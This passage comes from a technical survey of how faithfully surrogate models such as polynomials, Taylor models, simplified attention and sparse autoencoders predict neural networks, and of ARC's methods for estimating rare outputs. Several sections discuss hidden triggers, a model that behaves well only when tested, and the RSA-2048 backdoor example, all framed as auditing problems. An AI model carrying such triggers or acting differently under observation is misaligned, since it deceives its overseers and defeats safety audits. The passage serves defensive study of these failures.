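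Both bounds become loose when the Lipschitz constant L is large. L is usually estimated by multiplying one constant per layer, so 12 layers with a constant of 2 would give 4,096. Huang and colleagues analyzed a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart. Its estimated L was 874.5, and the analysis broke down after ten steps. They then trained a new network to imitate the controller, with a penalty on L. This reduced the estimate to 14.7 and made the analysis much tighter. As in encrypted inference, the proof then applies to the replacement network.

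### Taylor models

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, build the polynomial one layer at a time using Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that is guaranteed to contain the error throughout a stated region. Unlike the Taylor fits in the previous section, it includes a bound. ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial never falls below it, and the largest gap is at zero. Lowering the polynomial by half this gap gives a Taylor model for ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1:

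(x + 1)²/4 − 1/8, with an error of at most 1/8

At x = 0.5, the model gives a range from about 0.31 to 0.56, which contains the true value of 0.5. The guarantee holds only inside the region. At x = 3, which is outside it, the model gives a range from 3.75 to 4, which misses the true value of 3.

When a Taylor model passes through a later layer, the layer's weights multiply both its polynomial and its remainder. To keep the degree fixed, the method also moves higher-order terms into the remainder. Moving x³ into the remainder adds an uncertainty of ±1 if x ranges from −1 to 1, but only ±0.001 if x ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. A low-order Taylor model is therefore most useful on a small region.

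Remainders can also grow because the calculation ignores that they share a source. Suppose two units pass on the same uncertain value unchanged and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The uncertainty cancels, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two errors as independent and adds them. Huang and colleagues prevent this for the linear part of each layer by combining the weight matrices before applying them to the remainder.

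The largest example in the POLAR paper is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, compared with at most four in the 2019 work's examples. The quadrotor's controller has three hidden layers of 64 units each. POLAR bounded the quadrotor's motion over 50 control steps in about 21 minutes, whereas an earlier tool's remainders had reached 10¹⁵ by the fourth step.

Even with 12 variables, the bound depends heavily on the size of the region. When Huang and colleagues made the set of starting states eight times as wide in each direction, the remainder for one variable became about 600 times as wide, growing from 0.000062 to 0.037. These results used degree-four polynomials. Degree-two polynomials worked for the two smallest starting sets but gave no result for the two largest.

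More recent work reduces the computation required by restricting the polynomial or the network. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) keeps only linear terms or a limited set of quadratic ones, so the model's size grows with the square of the number of state variables. The remainder has to cover all the omitted terms.

*RampoNN* (2025) and *BernBRS* (2026) use networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials with trainable coefficients. On its interval, a Bernstein polynomial lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, which makes its range easy to bound. For example, the polynomial (x + 1)²/4 has coefficients 0, 0 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, so its values there lie between 0 and 1. *RampoNN* describes such bounds as practical even for networks with millions of parameters. But the network has to be designed and trained with these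 activations, so the method doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished ReLU or GELU network.

### Proven ranges for classifiers

Kern and colleagues apply proven bounds to encrypted classifiers. Starting at the first layer, a verification program calculates limits on the values that can enter each unit over all permitted inputs. They fit a polynomial to each unit within those limits and prove its maximum error. The program then includes this error when it calculates the limits for the next layer. In the finished network, no permitted input can push a value outside the range on which its polynomial was fitted.

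A further calculation bounds how far the polynomial version's outputs can differ from the original network's. The table compares this bound with the range of outputs that Kern and colleagues observed from the GELU networks on sample data.

| Task and hidden layers | Degree per unit | Observed outputs, GELU | Proven error, GELU | Proven error, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, 2 layers | 27 | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.000004 | 0.75 |
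| Handwritten digits, 4 layers | 119 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.0003 | 2.9 |
| Handwritten digits, 6 layers | 119 | −40.3 to 16.7 | 0.046 | 9.3 |
| Photographs, smaller network | 247 | −13.9 to 17.2 | 0.93 | 49 |
| Photographs, larger network | 247 | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.6 | 111 |

For the smaller GELU networks, the bound is tight enough to be very useful. Adding two hidden layers to the digit classifier makes the bound about 150 times as large, and for the larger photograph network it is more than half the width of the observed output range. The bounds are looser for ReLU networks throughout, because raising the polynomial's degree reduces the error at ReLU's corner only slowly. Kern and colleagues trained these networks with a penalty that encourages tight ranges, so the weights were favourable. They expect loose bounds for deeper architectures.

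A polynomial fitted to a proven range is usually less accurate on typical inputs than one fitted to a measured range, because a proven range has to include extreme cases and so is usually wider. The larger photograph classifier kept its accuracy of 77.3% with measured ranges, but its accuracy fell to 75.1% with proven ones. At degree 119 instead of 247, it fell to 65.2%.

### What each guarantee covers

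In most encrypted inference, the guarantee of small error applies to each activation function separately, and only when the value it receives lies within the polynomial's interval. A rare input may push a value outside that interval, and nobody can detect this while the data are encrypted. An auditor, who works with unencrypted data, can at least check every value and discard the surrogate's prediction if any falls outside its interval.

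A certified error bound covers the whole network and every input in the region, however rare. If the polynomial never exceeds 3 in the region and its error is at most 0.5, the network can't exceed 3.5 there. Even a very low FVU doesn't support that conclusion. The auditor still has to find the polynomial's maximum, which can be difficult with many variables, although Bernstein coefficients provide an upper limit. The error bound must also be small compared with the distance to the dangerous threshold. For example, a bound of 18.6 would be useless if a change of 2 in the output mattered.

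### Obstacles in language models

The controller methods cannot be applied directly to networks with hundreds of inputs. A Bernstein polynomial of degree one in each of 768 inputs requires evaluating the network at all 2⁷⁶⁸ (about 10²³¹) corners of a box. A general Taylor model of degree four has 1,820 coefficients per output with 12 inputs but about 14.7 billion with 768. The internal vectors of Llama-3-8B are even wider, with 4,096 entries, and each of its MLPs has 14,336 hidden units.

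An auditor could follow Kern and colleagues and approximate each activation function separately, which avoids listing all the coefficients, but the errors then add up across units. Suppose an MLP the size of GPT-2's has 3,072 ReLU units, and each unit's quadratic is off by at most 1.7, as in the earlier example that covered the full range of inputs. If every unit contributes to an output with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, adding the worst cases gives an error bound of about 266. The real error would be much smaller because many of the units' errors would cancel, but a proof has to establish how much cancellation is certain.

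The shape of the region also matters. GPT-2's normalisation keeps every input vector within a ball of radius 27.7. A box that contains this ball has corners at a distance of 768 from the centre, which no prompt can produce. For a unit with 768 weights of equal size, the range of possible inputs is about 28 times as wide over the box as over the ball. Verification methods that work with boxes would therefore lose most of the information that normalisation provides.

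Even the ball is much larger than necessary. Prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so prompts of a fixed length produce only a finite, scattered set of activation vectors, which has no simple description. A useful region would have to contain every vector that the prompts of interest can produce, but not so many others that the bound becomes meaningless. Intervals from sample text are narrow but can miss unusual prompts, just as the MNIST ranges missed some USPS digits. Proven intervals avoid this problem but tend to widen with every layer.

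Fan and colleagues describe a few entries that are consistently very large in several layers, and special tokens at the start of a text whose activations can be far larger than those of later tokens. A single interval that covers these outliers is much wider than necessary for most tokens. An auditor could use separate regions for the first token and for later ones, or rotate the coordinates as Fan and colleagues do, but would still have to prove that no unusual prompt produces an outlier elsewhere.

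A smaller goal is to certify a box around the activations from one known prompt. POLAR's results suggest that the bound could be much tighter on a small region, and it would cover every activation vector in the box, including ones that no test has produced. But the auditor would first need a prompt close enough to the dangerous input, and a hidden trigger may lie far from every prompt the auditor has tried.

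## Simplified transformers tested on unfamiliar inputs

Proven error bounds are impractical for most language models, but an auditor can still measure how well a surrogate predicts a network on a new kind of input. Several researchers have run such tests on simplified transformers. Most of their simplifications are not polynomials, so the error sizes don't apply to polynomial surrogates, but the test design does. A researcher chooses a surrogate that matches the network well on familiar inputs, then compares the two on inputs from a different distribution.

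### Strings of brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([]{}). Each closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The language had 20 types of bracket, and the 200,000 training strings nested them at most ten deep. Because the language is artificial, an experimenter can specify exactly what is new about a test string.

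Some test strings had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but with different bracket types. Others had patterns that never occurred in training, and a third group had deeper nesting, up to 20 levels. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets. The trained models were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

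The first attention layer appears to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses that depth to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer. The attention score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one token's query vector and the other's key vector.

Two of the simplifications used the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings. Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which these vectors are largest, and the simplified model keeps only the first few directions. Clustering replaces each vector with the nearest of a small set of averages. A third simplification, one-hot attention, needs no data and gives all the attention to the token with the highest score.

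With only four dimensions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Agreement was also lower on the deeper strings, and clustering led to similar gaps. An auditor who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions were enough.

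One-hot attention matched the original on both familiar and new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings. On those strings, the original sometimes gives the correct bracket the most attention but still answers wrongly because too much of its attention goes to other brackets. One-hot attention removes this source of error. A surrogate can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

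### What the simplified models lost

Friedman and colleagues found that the reduced vectors capture coarse features, such as the parity of a bracket's depth (whether it is odd or even). These features can be enough on easy strings. Suppose a model matches each closing bracket with the most recent opening bracket whose depth has the same parity. This rule is always right on strings at most two deep, such as ([]). In ([{}]), however, it wrongly matches the last bracket, at depth one, with the curly opening bracket at depth three.

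A simplified model with eight dimensions reproduced many of the original network's mistakes. At shallower depths, both tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. But the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded, so it did not predict the original's behavior on deeper strings.

The simplified model fails on these inputs because it lacks directions that account for little of the variation in the training strings. The surrogate's degree can't be the cause, since an attention score is still quadratic in the layer's inputs when the keys and queries have only four dimensions.

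Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons why a direction might look unimportant. The data used for the simplification may not contain the relevant feature, or the network may represent the feature only weakly. More varied data would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

### Computer code

The second experiment used larger models that predict the next character in computer code. They had four layers, each with four attention heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. Friedman and colleagues trained the models on Java functions, simplified one head at a time, and measured how often the simplified and original models agreed on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It was not visibly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because the surrounding code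 provides other clues about which bracket comes next.

The gaps were larger for predictions that require an exact rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Hidden triggers, which auditors most want to find, also depend on exact conditions, so a surrogate may be least reliable at predicting the behaviour they cause.

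These models are much smaller than current language models. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one component at a time, and they expect simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger gaps.

### Errors in both directions

If a surrogate fails where the network succeeds, an auditor might conclude that the network lacks an ability it has. The four-dimensional bracket model would mislead an auditor in this way. An auditor might also miss a failure if the surrogate succeeds where the network fails, as one-hot attention did on deeper strings. A surrogate that always overestimated the danger would still be useful, since a clean result would be reassuring. But simplification erred in both directions in the bracket experiments, so no fixed safety margin can correct for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, raises the same issue in questioning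 whether finding no "deception circuits" in a simplified model would show that the original is safe.

A linear surrogate can also look better than the network it replaces. *Faithful to What?* reports a test on Californian house prices, using a network with 128 ReLU units. Both the network and its surrogate were fitted using data from areas in the middle 80% by income. The table compares them on those areas and on the two income groups left out of training. The last two columns give each model's root mean squared error in predicting actual prices.

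| Income group | FVU of surrogate | Network's price error | Surrogate's price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 35% | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 71% | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 35% | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the highest group, the network's price error rose sharply and the surrogate became more accurate than the network. The surrogate's FVU was about the same as in the middle group, so it didn't indicate this change. In the lowest group the FVU doubled, but the surrogate's typical error may not have, because FVU also rises when the network's outputs vary less.

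In the earlier medical insurance example, the linear surrogate closely matched the network but had an R² of only 0.67 against actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a line fitted directly to the costs. If the network had predicted the true average cost for every kind of customer, its best linear surrogate would have been the same as the best line for the costs. The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 must therefore come from the network's own errors, an imperfect surrogate fit or chance differences between samples. The network's advantage over a line must come from its nonlinear part, which a linear surrogate omits even when it scores highly for matching the network.

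### Sparse replacements on shifted text

Researchers who study language models now often replace parts of a model with sparse approximations. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector from a few entries, called features, in a large learned dictionary. A transcoder also uses a few features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it replaces the same component as a polynomial surrogate for an MLP.

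Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured how well two sparse autoencoders worked on specialised text. They trained one on Qwen-2.5-7B's activations on educational web pages and used a published one for Llama-3.1-8B. For each kind of specialised text, they trained a small add-on with 1,024 features to predict the autoencoder's error. The table shows their results converted to FVU.

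| Test text | Qwen | Qwen with add-on | Llama | Llama with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 28% | 28% | 33% | 32–33% |
| UN debates | 31% | 23% | 33% | 24% |
| Chemistry | 43% | 28% | 45% | 30% |
| Russian | 55% | 28% | 34% | 29% |

Russian text nearly doubled the FVU for Qwen but barely changed it for Llama, so an auditor can't predict the increase from the type of text alone. The add-ons brought the scores on specialised text back to the level for general text or better, with almost no effect on general text. This suggests that the original data covered specialised text poorly, although the add-ons also made the surrogate larger. Retraining the whole Qwen autoencoder on UN debates lowered the FVU on the debates even more than the add-ons did, to 15%, but raised it to 49% on general text.

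The fit can also be poor here despite a low overall FVU, as it was in GPT-2's block 2. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for the same Qwen model explained 99.96% of the variance overall. One direction accounted for nearly all of that variance, and the autoencoders failed to explain 33% of the variance outside it.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tested transcoders as replacements for MLPs. On prompts designed to make a model state falsehoods, this substitution changed GPT-2's average next-token loss by 0.047. Lim and colleagues then adjusted the transcoder's output directions using about 2,000 activations from the new prompts, which cut the change to 0.0014. The same method helped much less with Pythia-1.4B, where the change fell from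 0.035 to 0.028.

Lim and colleagues also prove that the main directions of the activations can rotate only in proportion to the change in their second moments, the averages of products of two entries. A large rotation therefore requires a change that an auditor could measure. But a single rare input would barely affect the measurement, as with the moment test described earlier. Like the add-ons, their correction needs examples of the new inputs.

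*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that one common type of autoencoder reconstructed activations well on unfamiliar images. Classifiers also generally did better on these images when they used autoencoder features instead of the original activations, except with one model. But in language models, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that classifiers built on autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary ones on eight shifted data sets. These classification results are only indirect evidence about surrogates, since a feature can help a classifier without accurately predicting what the network will do.

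### The right output for the wrong reason

A replacement can closely match a component's output on ordinary data while calculating it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, gives an example in which the original function takes the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU units per input do this exactly, and a transcoder trained on random data learned nearly the same solution. Olah then repeated one data point, with a 1 in each of its first three entries and zeros elsewhere, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this point and output the memorised answer.

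Suppose the extra feature adds the first three entries, subtracts 2, applies ReLU, and writes the result to the first three outputs. If no other feature responds, the repeated point gives the correct output of 1 in each of those positions. Doubling the point gives 4 in each position, but the correct value is 2.

Olah reduced the problem by training the transcoder to match the function's derivatives as well as its outputs. An analyst could do the same with a polynomial. But matching derivatives can't reveal a trigger that never fires on the fitting data, because an inactive ReLU unit's output and derivatives are both zero.

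### Stating the question before fitting

The failures in this section share a cause, which is that researchers measured a surrogate on one set of questions and could easily have relied on it for another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating every explanation of a network as a statistical surrogate, with three choices stated in advance. These are the distribution of questions that the surrogate should answer, the surrogates allowed, and the measure of error. The surrogate's risk is then:

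risk = E[error between the network's answer and the surrogate's answer]

Risk is the average error over the stated distribution of questions. For a least-squares quadratic, each question is what the network outputs on an input from the fitting distribution, the allowed surrogates are quadratics, and the error is squared error. The lowest risk an allowed surrogate can achieve is the structural model error. An auditor interested in rare inputs needs a different distribution of questions.

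Several surrogates may also fit the data equally well. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the fitting data, then x₁² and x₁x₂ give the same output on every example. On an unusual input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −3, they give 9 and −9. The paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, and notes that asking fewer questions can never narrow the set that fits perfectly.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found what looked like meaningful brain activity. Similarly, a simple classifier can find signs of positive or negative sentiment in the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on random or partly trained networks as a control.

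### A decisive test for a polynomial surrogate

An experimenter could test a polynomial surrogate on the same bracket models by replacing one MLP with a quadratic fitted to the training strings, fixing its coefficients, and comparing the altered model with the original on new patterns and deeper nesting. The rest of the model would be unchanged, so any disagreement would come from the quadratic. The experimenter could then replace every MLP to see whether the errors accumulate.

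The comparison should cover individual predictions as well as overall accuracy. A weakness of the MNIST test was that it compared only overall accuracy. The comparison should also count separately the strings that only the original model gets right and those that only the altered model gets right. If the quadratic fails, refitting it to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar strings, as suggested earlier for ordinary text, would show whether the problem was poor coverage in the fitting data or too low a degree.

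*Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, recommends input shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. In the bracket task, strings three or more levels deep would do this for the odd-or-even rule.

A surrogate might have captured the bracket rule rather than the particular network, so a control should test whether it predicts its own network's choices better than those of a network from another training run. On new patterns, where trained networks are nearly perfect, almost any good model of the task will agree with them, so inputs on which similar networks disagree are more informative. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 models trained on strings with one type of bracket, which followed several different rules on unfamiliar data. Their internal activity on familiar strings helped to predict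 which rule each one would follow.

None of these strings contains a deliberately hidden behaviour, so the experimenter should also train a second network with a rare trigger. If surrogates for the two networks make the same predictions on triggered strings, the method can't detect the trigger. The experimenter should fit both surrogates without triggered examples, because a real auditor wouldn't have any.

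Each of Friedman and colleagues' unfamiliar test sets has 20,000 strings. Even if a surrogate agreed with the network on 20,000 independent strings, an experimenter could be 95% confident only that the two disagree on fewer than about one in 6,700 strings of that kind.

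## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

An auditor can estimate how often a rare output occurs from the distribution of values inside the network, without predicting the output for any single input. Hermite expansions can help calculate this distribution from the weights.

Wilson Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, published a method of this kind in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study MLPs with n inputs, several hidden layers of n ReLU units each, and random Gaussian weights. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. ARC's method takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output without running it. The usual approach, Monte Carlo sampling, runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results, which gives a mean squared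 error equal to the variance of the output divided by N.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC calls the method cumulant propagation. It describes the distribution of values at each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The third cumulant of a single value measures how lopsided its distribution is, and third-order cumulants of several values measure relationships that covariances miss. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian. The analyst chooses a maximum order K, and Wu and colleagues tried K from one to four.

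The calculation moves through the network one layer at a time:

1. The inputs start with means of zero, variances of one, and all other cumulants equal to zero.
2. A weight matrix W turns the mean vector μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. Higher-order cumulants change in the same way, with one factor of W for each index. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each activation function g, the method takes a Gaussian variable Y with the same estimated mean μ and variance σ² as the value z that enters the unit. It calculates the Hermite coefficients of g for this Gaussian, then combines them with the incoming cumulants to estimate the cumulants of the outputs. This step is approximate, because it keeps only a limited number of terms.
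4. After the last matrix, the means are the estimated average outputs.

In step 3, the first few terms for a unit's average output are:

E[g(z)] ≈ g₀ + g₃κ₃/6 + g₄κ₄/24, where gₖ = E[g(Y) Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ)]/σᵏ

Here κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of z. The leading term g₀ is the average of g over the Gaussian. There are no terms with g₁ or g₂, because Y already has the right mean and variance.

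### From one neuron to a rare event

Suppose a neuron computes y = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and applies ReLU. The mean of y is zero and its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Since y is exactly Gaussian, the average output is g₀, or 0.399. The average squared output is 0.5, so the variance of the output is 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341. The output is not Gaussian, because half of its values are zero. Its third cumulant is 0.326.

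Suppose 100 neurons of this kind, each with its own inputs, feed into one unit in the next layer with weights of 0.1. Cumulants of independent values add, and multiplying a value by w multiplies its cumulant of order k by wᵏ. The weighted sum therefore has a mean of 3.99, a variance of 0.341 and a third cumulant of 0.0326. If the unit outputs 1 when this sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, its average output is the probability that the sum exceeds the threshold.

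For a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, a Gaussian gives a probability of 0.00135. The third-order term adds about 0.00097. The table compares the estimates with the true probability for two thresholds.

| Threshold above the mean | Gaussian only | With third cumulant | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.00135 | 0.0023 | about 0.0024 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ | about 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

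Including the third cumulant removes nearly all of the error at three standard deviations. The corrected estimate is still too low by a factor of about eight at six standard deviations, because the formula omits cumulants that have a larger effect farther into the tail.

### Why the average can be right when the polynomial is wrong

In an earlier example, an auditor replaced GELU with a quadratic and counted how often the quadratic exceeded 6, which overstated the probability by a factor of about 11,000. Cumulant propagation instead treats the threshold as one more activation function and averages it over the estimated distribution, without counting how often a polynomial crosses the threshold.

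The difference is subtle, because cutting off the formula above after the third-order term gives the same number as averaging the threshold function's best cubic approximation over the estimated distribution. For a standard Gaussian input and a threshold of 3, that cubic gives 0.43 at an input of 4, where the true output is 1, and −0.22 at −4, where the true output is 0. These values are useless as predictions, but the cubic's average over the Gaussian is exactly right, because every Hermite polynomial above degree zero averages to zero.

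The technical supplement to Wu and colleagues' paper explains why a truncated Taylor series would fail here. The variance of a unit's input stays roughly constant as the network widens, so the series has infinitely many terms that don't shrink with width. Cutting it off anywhere therefore leaves an error that widening the network doesn't reduce. Adding up all those terms gives the Gaussian averages used as Hermite coefficients. The remaining terms involve third and higher cumulants, which do shrink with width because a sum of many weakly related values is close to Gaussian.

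For activation functions such as ReLU, Wu and colleagues expect the error after a fixed number of terms of the remaining series to shrink as the network gets wider. They don't expect the series to converge at any fixed width. Their proofs cover only polynomial activations, so the evidence for ReLU comes from experiments.

Variances need separate treatment. If the inputs to two ReLU units are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the covariance of the outputs is:

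0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + …

In a random network of width 256, ρ is typically around 1/16, so the first term is accurate to about 2%. But a unit's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of the true 0.341, whatever the width. Wu and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the average of g² directly, and they use a similar approach for higher-order cumulants in which a unit appears more than once. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises some of the cumulants of the next order. Without the corrections for repeated indices, the method's error no longer shrank as the networks got wider, and it performed worse than sampling.

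### Results for random networks

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the most efficient versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. Results for GELU and tanh networks were similar.

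They conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n. If the error follows this formula, doubling the depth multiplies the fourth-order (K = 4) error by 16, while the error of sampling with a fixed number of inputs stays the same. Doubling the width as well would cancel the increase. The theorem behind the method concerns the average error over random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for the network an auditor examines.

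To test rare events, Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 for inputs above 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the third-order method about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. For a one-in-a-million event, sampling that many inputs gives an estimate of zero more than 99% of the time, and otherwise gives one at least about 176 times too high. The average squared error of sampling is therefore larger than that of always answering zero.

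Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities of about two in a million. It was more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in 100 million. Below that, no method was much better than always estimating zero.

One alternative was to estimate the mean and variance of the value entering the threshold from samples, then assume a Gaussian tail. Adding a third cumulant measured from the samples improved on this, and calculating it from the weights did better still. The experiment didn't include importance sampling, which oversamples rare events, so it doesn't show that cumulants beat the best available sampling method.

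### What changes in a trained network

The experiments depend on inputs with a known Gaussian distribution and on random weights, but a trained network's weights are no longer random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm starts from a Gaussian and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it, but training can make particular higher-order deviations much more important.

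For example, suppose ten features each take the value 1 or −1, and a dangerous output occurs only when all ten equal 1. The first nine are independent and equally likely to take either value. The dangerous output has probability 1/512 if the tenth feature is always the product of the other nine, and probability zero if it is always minus that product. Every cumulant up to order nine is the same in both cases, so a method that uses only cumulants up to order three or four can't distinguish them.

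Tracking every cumulant isn't practical, because the number of cumulants grows with their order as steeply as the number of a polynomial's coefficients grows with its degree. ARC suspects the algorithm will need "advice" that identifies the important terms and is updated a little with each step of training. The main unsolved part of the programme is how to produce this advice.

ARC ultimately wants to use such estimates during training. Ordinary training may never sample a very rare but very harmful event, and so can't teach the network to avoid it, but gradient descent could reduce an estimate of the event's probability. As a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising an estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

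### Tests on small language models

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) had already tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs in trained transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a given token as its next one. The eight input distributions included random hexadecimal characters, Python code and English words, and each token in a prompt was independent of the others. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model.

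Two of the methods use importance sampling. The auditor draws inputs from a new distribution in which the event is more common, then weights each input by its original probability divided by its new one. For the earlier unit that fires when a standard Gaussian input exceeds 4, the typical error is about 7% of the true probability with 1,000 inputs from a Gaussian centred on 4, compared with about 560% with 1,000 ordinary samples.

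For language models, the difficulty is finding a suitable new distribution. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses gradients to favour tokens that raise the target's score, treating each position in the prompt separately. The other takes a guided random walk through whole prompts, so it can find tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

Activation extrapolation works without an example of the rare output. The simplest version records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each run, fits a Gaussian to these differences, and calculates the chance that the difference reaches zero. A more elaborate version splits the model's final activation vector into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. If the two are independent, the auditor can pair any recorded component with any recorded remainder, so 65,000 runs yield more than four billion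 artificial activation vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that produce the target token.

Both importance sampling methods beat both forms of activation extrapolation. Treating each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. The Gaussian extrapolation was barely better than giving the best constant answer. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. An auditor who doesn't know the true probabilities couldn't fit such a curve, so the raw estimates might be less useful than the scores suggest.

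Importance sampling can't work when inputs that produce the rare output are too hard to find. ARC's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns its input into 256 scrambled bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but one can estimate the output's probability as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random.

### The matching sampling principle

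ARC conjectures more broadly that analysing a network's structure can always be at least as accurate as sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain with a harmful output that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing all three together would take about 10¹⁸ samples. An analyst who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the estimates.

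*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal view by a researcher at ARC, states the average-case version of the matching sampling principle. For any architecture and level of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator should do at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of the architecture. Wu and colleagues go further, conjecturing that a mechanistic method with access to the training history can match any estimation procedure. They call this conjecture bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

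"Mechanistic" has no precise definition, but the working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The post gives the example of estimating how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 do. A sampling estimate would be 52%. A mechanistic estimate that starts from an even split would add the 20 numbers above the expected 500 and keep the unchecked numbers at 50%, so it would barely change. This caution makes sense for a model that might behave well whenever it is being tested, since good behaviour in 100 tests would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

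### Objections to low probability estimation

A former ARC researcher argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that estimating the probability of rare outputs may be impossible for realistic systems. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, when given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words ending in a specific death threat. A story could reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways, and the researcher sees no method for adding up their probabilities.

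The probability of a rare output can also depend on how often properties of the input occur together. Suppose a model becomes dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three occur together in about one in 10¹¹ prompts if the properties are independent, but in one in 5,000 if they always occur together. The true rate depends on how people write prompts, which we may not be able to learn from the network's weights.

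An adversary could also choose a trigger that no test distribution is likely to include. The critic recalls an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, in which an AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factorised. A random guess at one of the factors would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would therefore be too small to be useful as a warning, although the system would certainly fail once someone published the factors.

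According to the critic, ARC usually replies that its estimates only have to reflect what the model "knows" about the probability. After a year at ARC, the critic still couldn't explain what this standard meant. The critic adds that ARC acknowledges the RSA-2048 problem but has proposed no solution.

The criticism predates the results for random MLPs and, according to the ARC post, much of the current research agenda. For real inputs, the post proposes learning the distribution from samples while analysing the model mechanistically. The stated reason is that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. This approach still requires some prior assumptions about the distribution.

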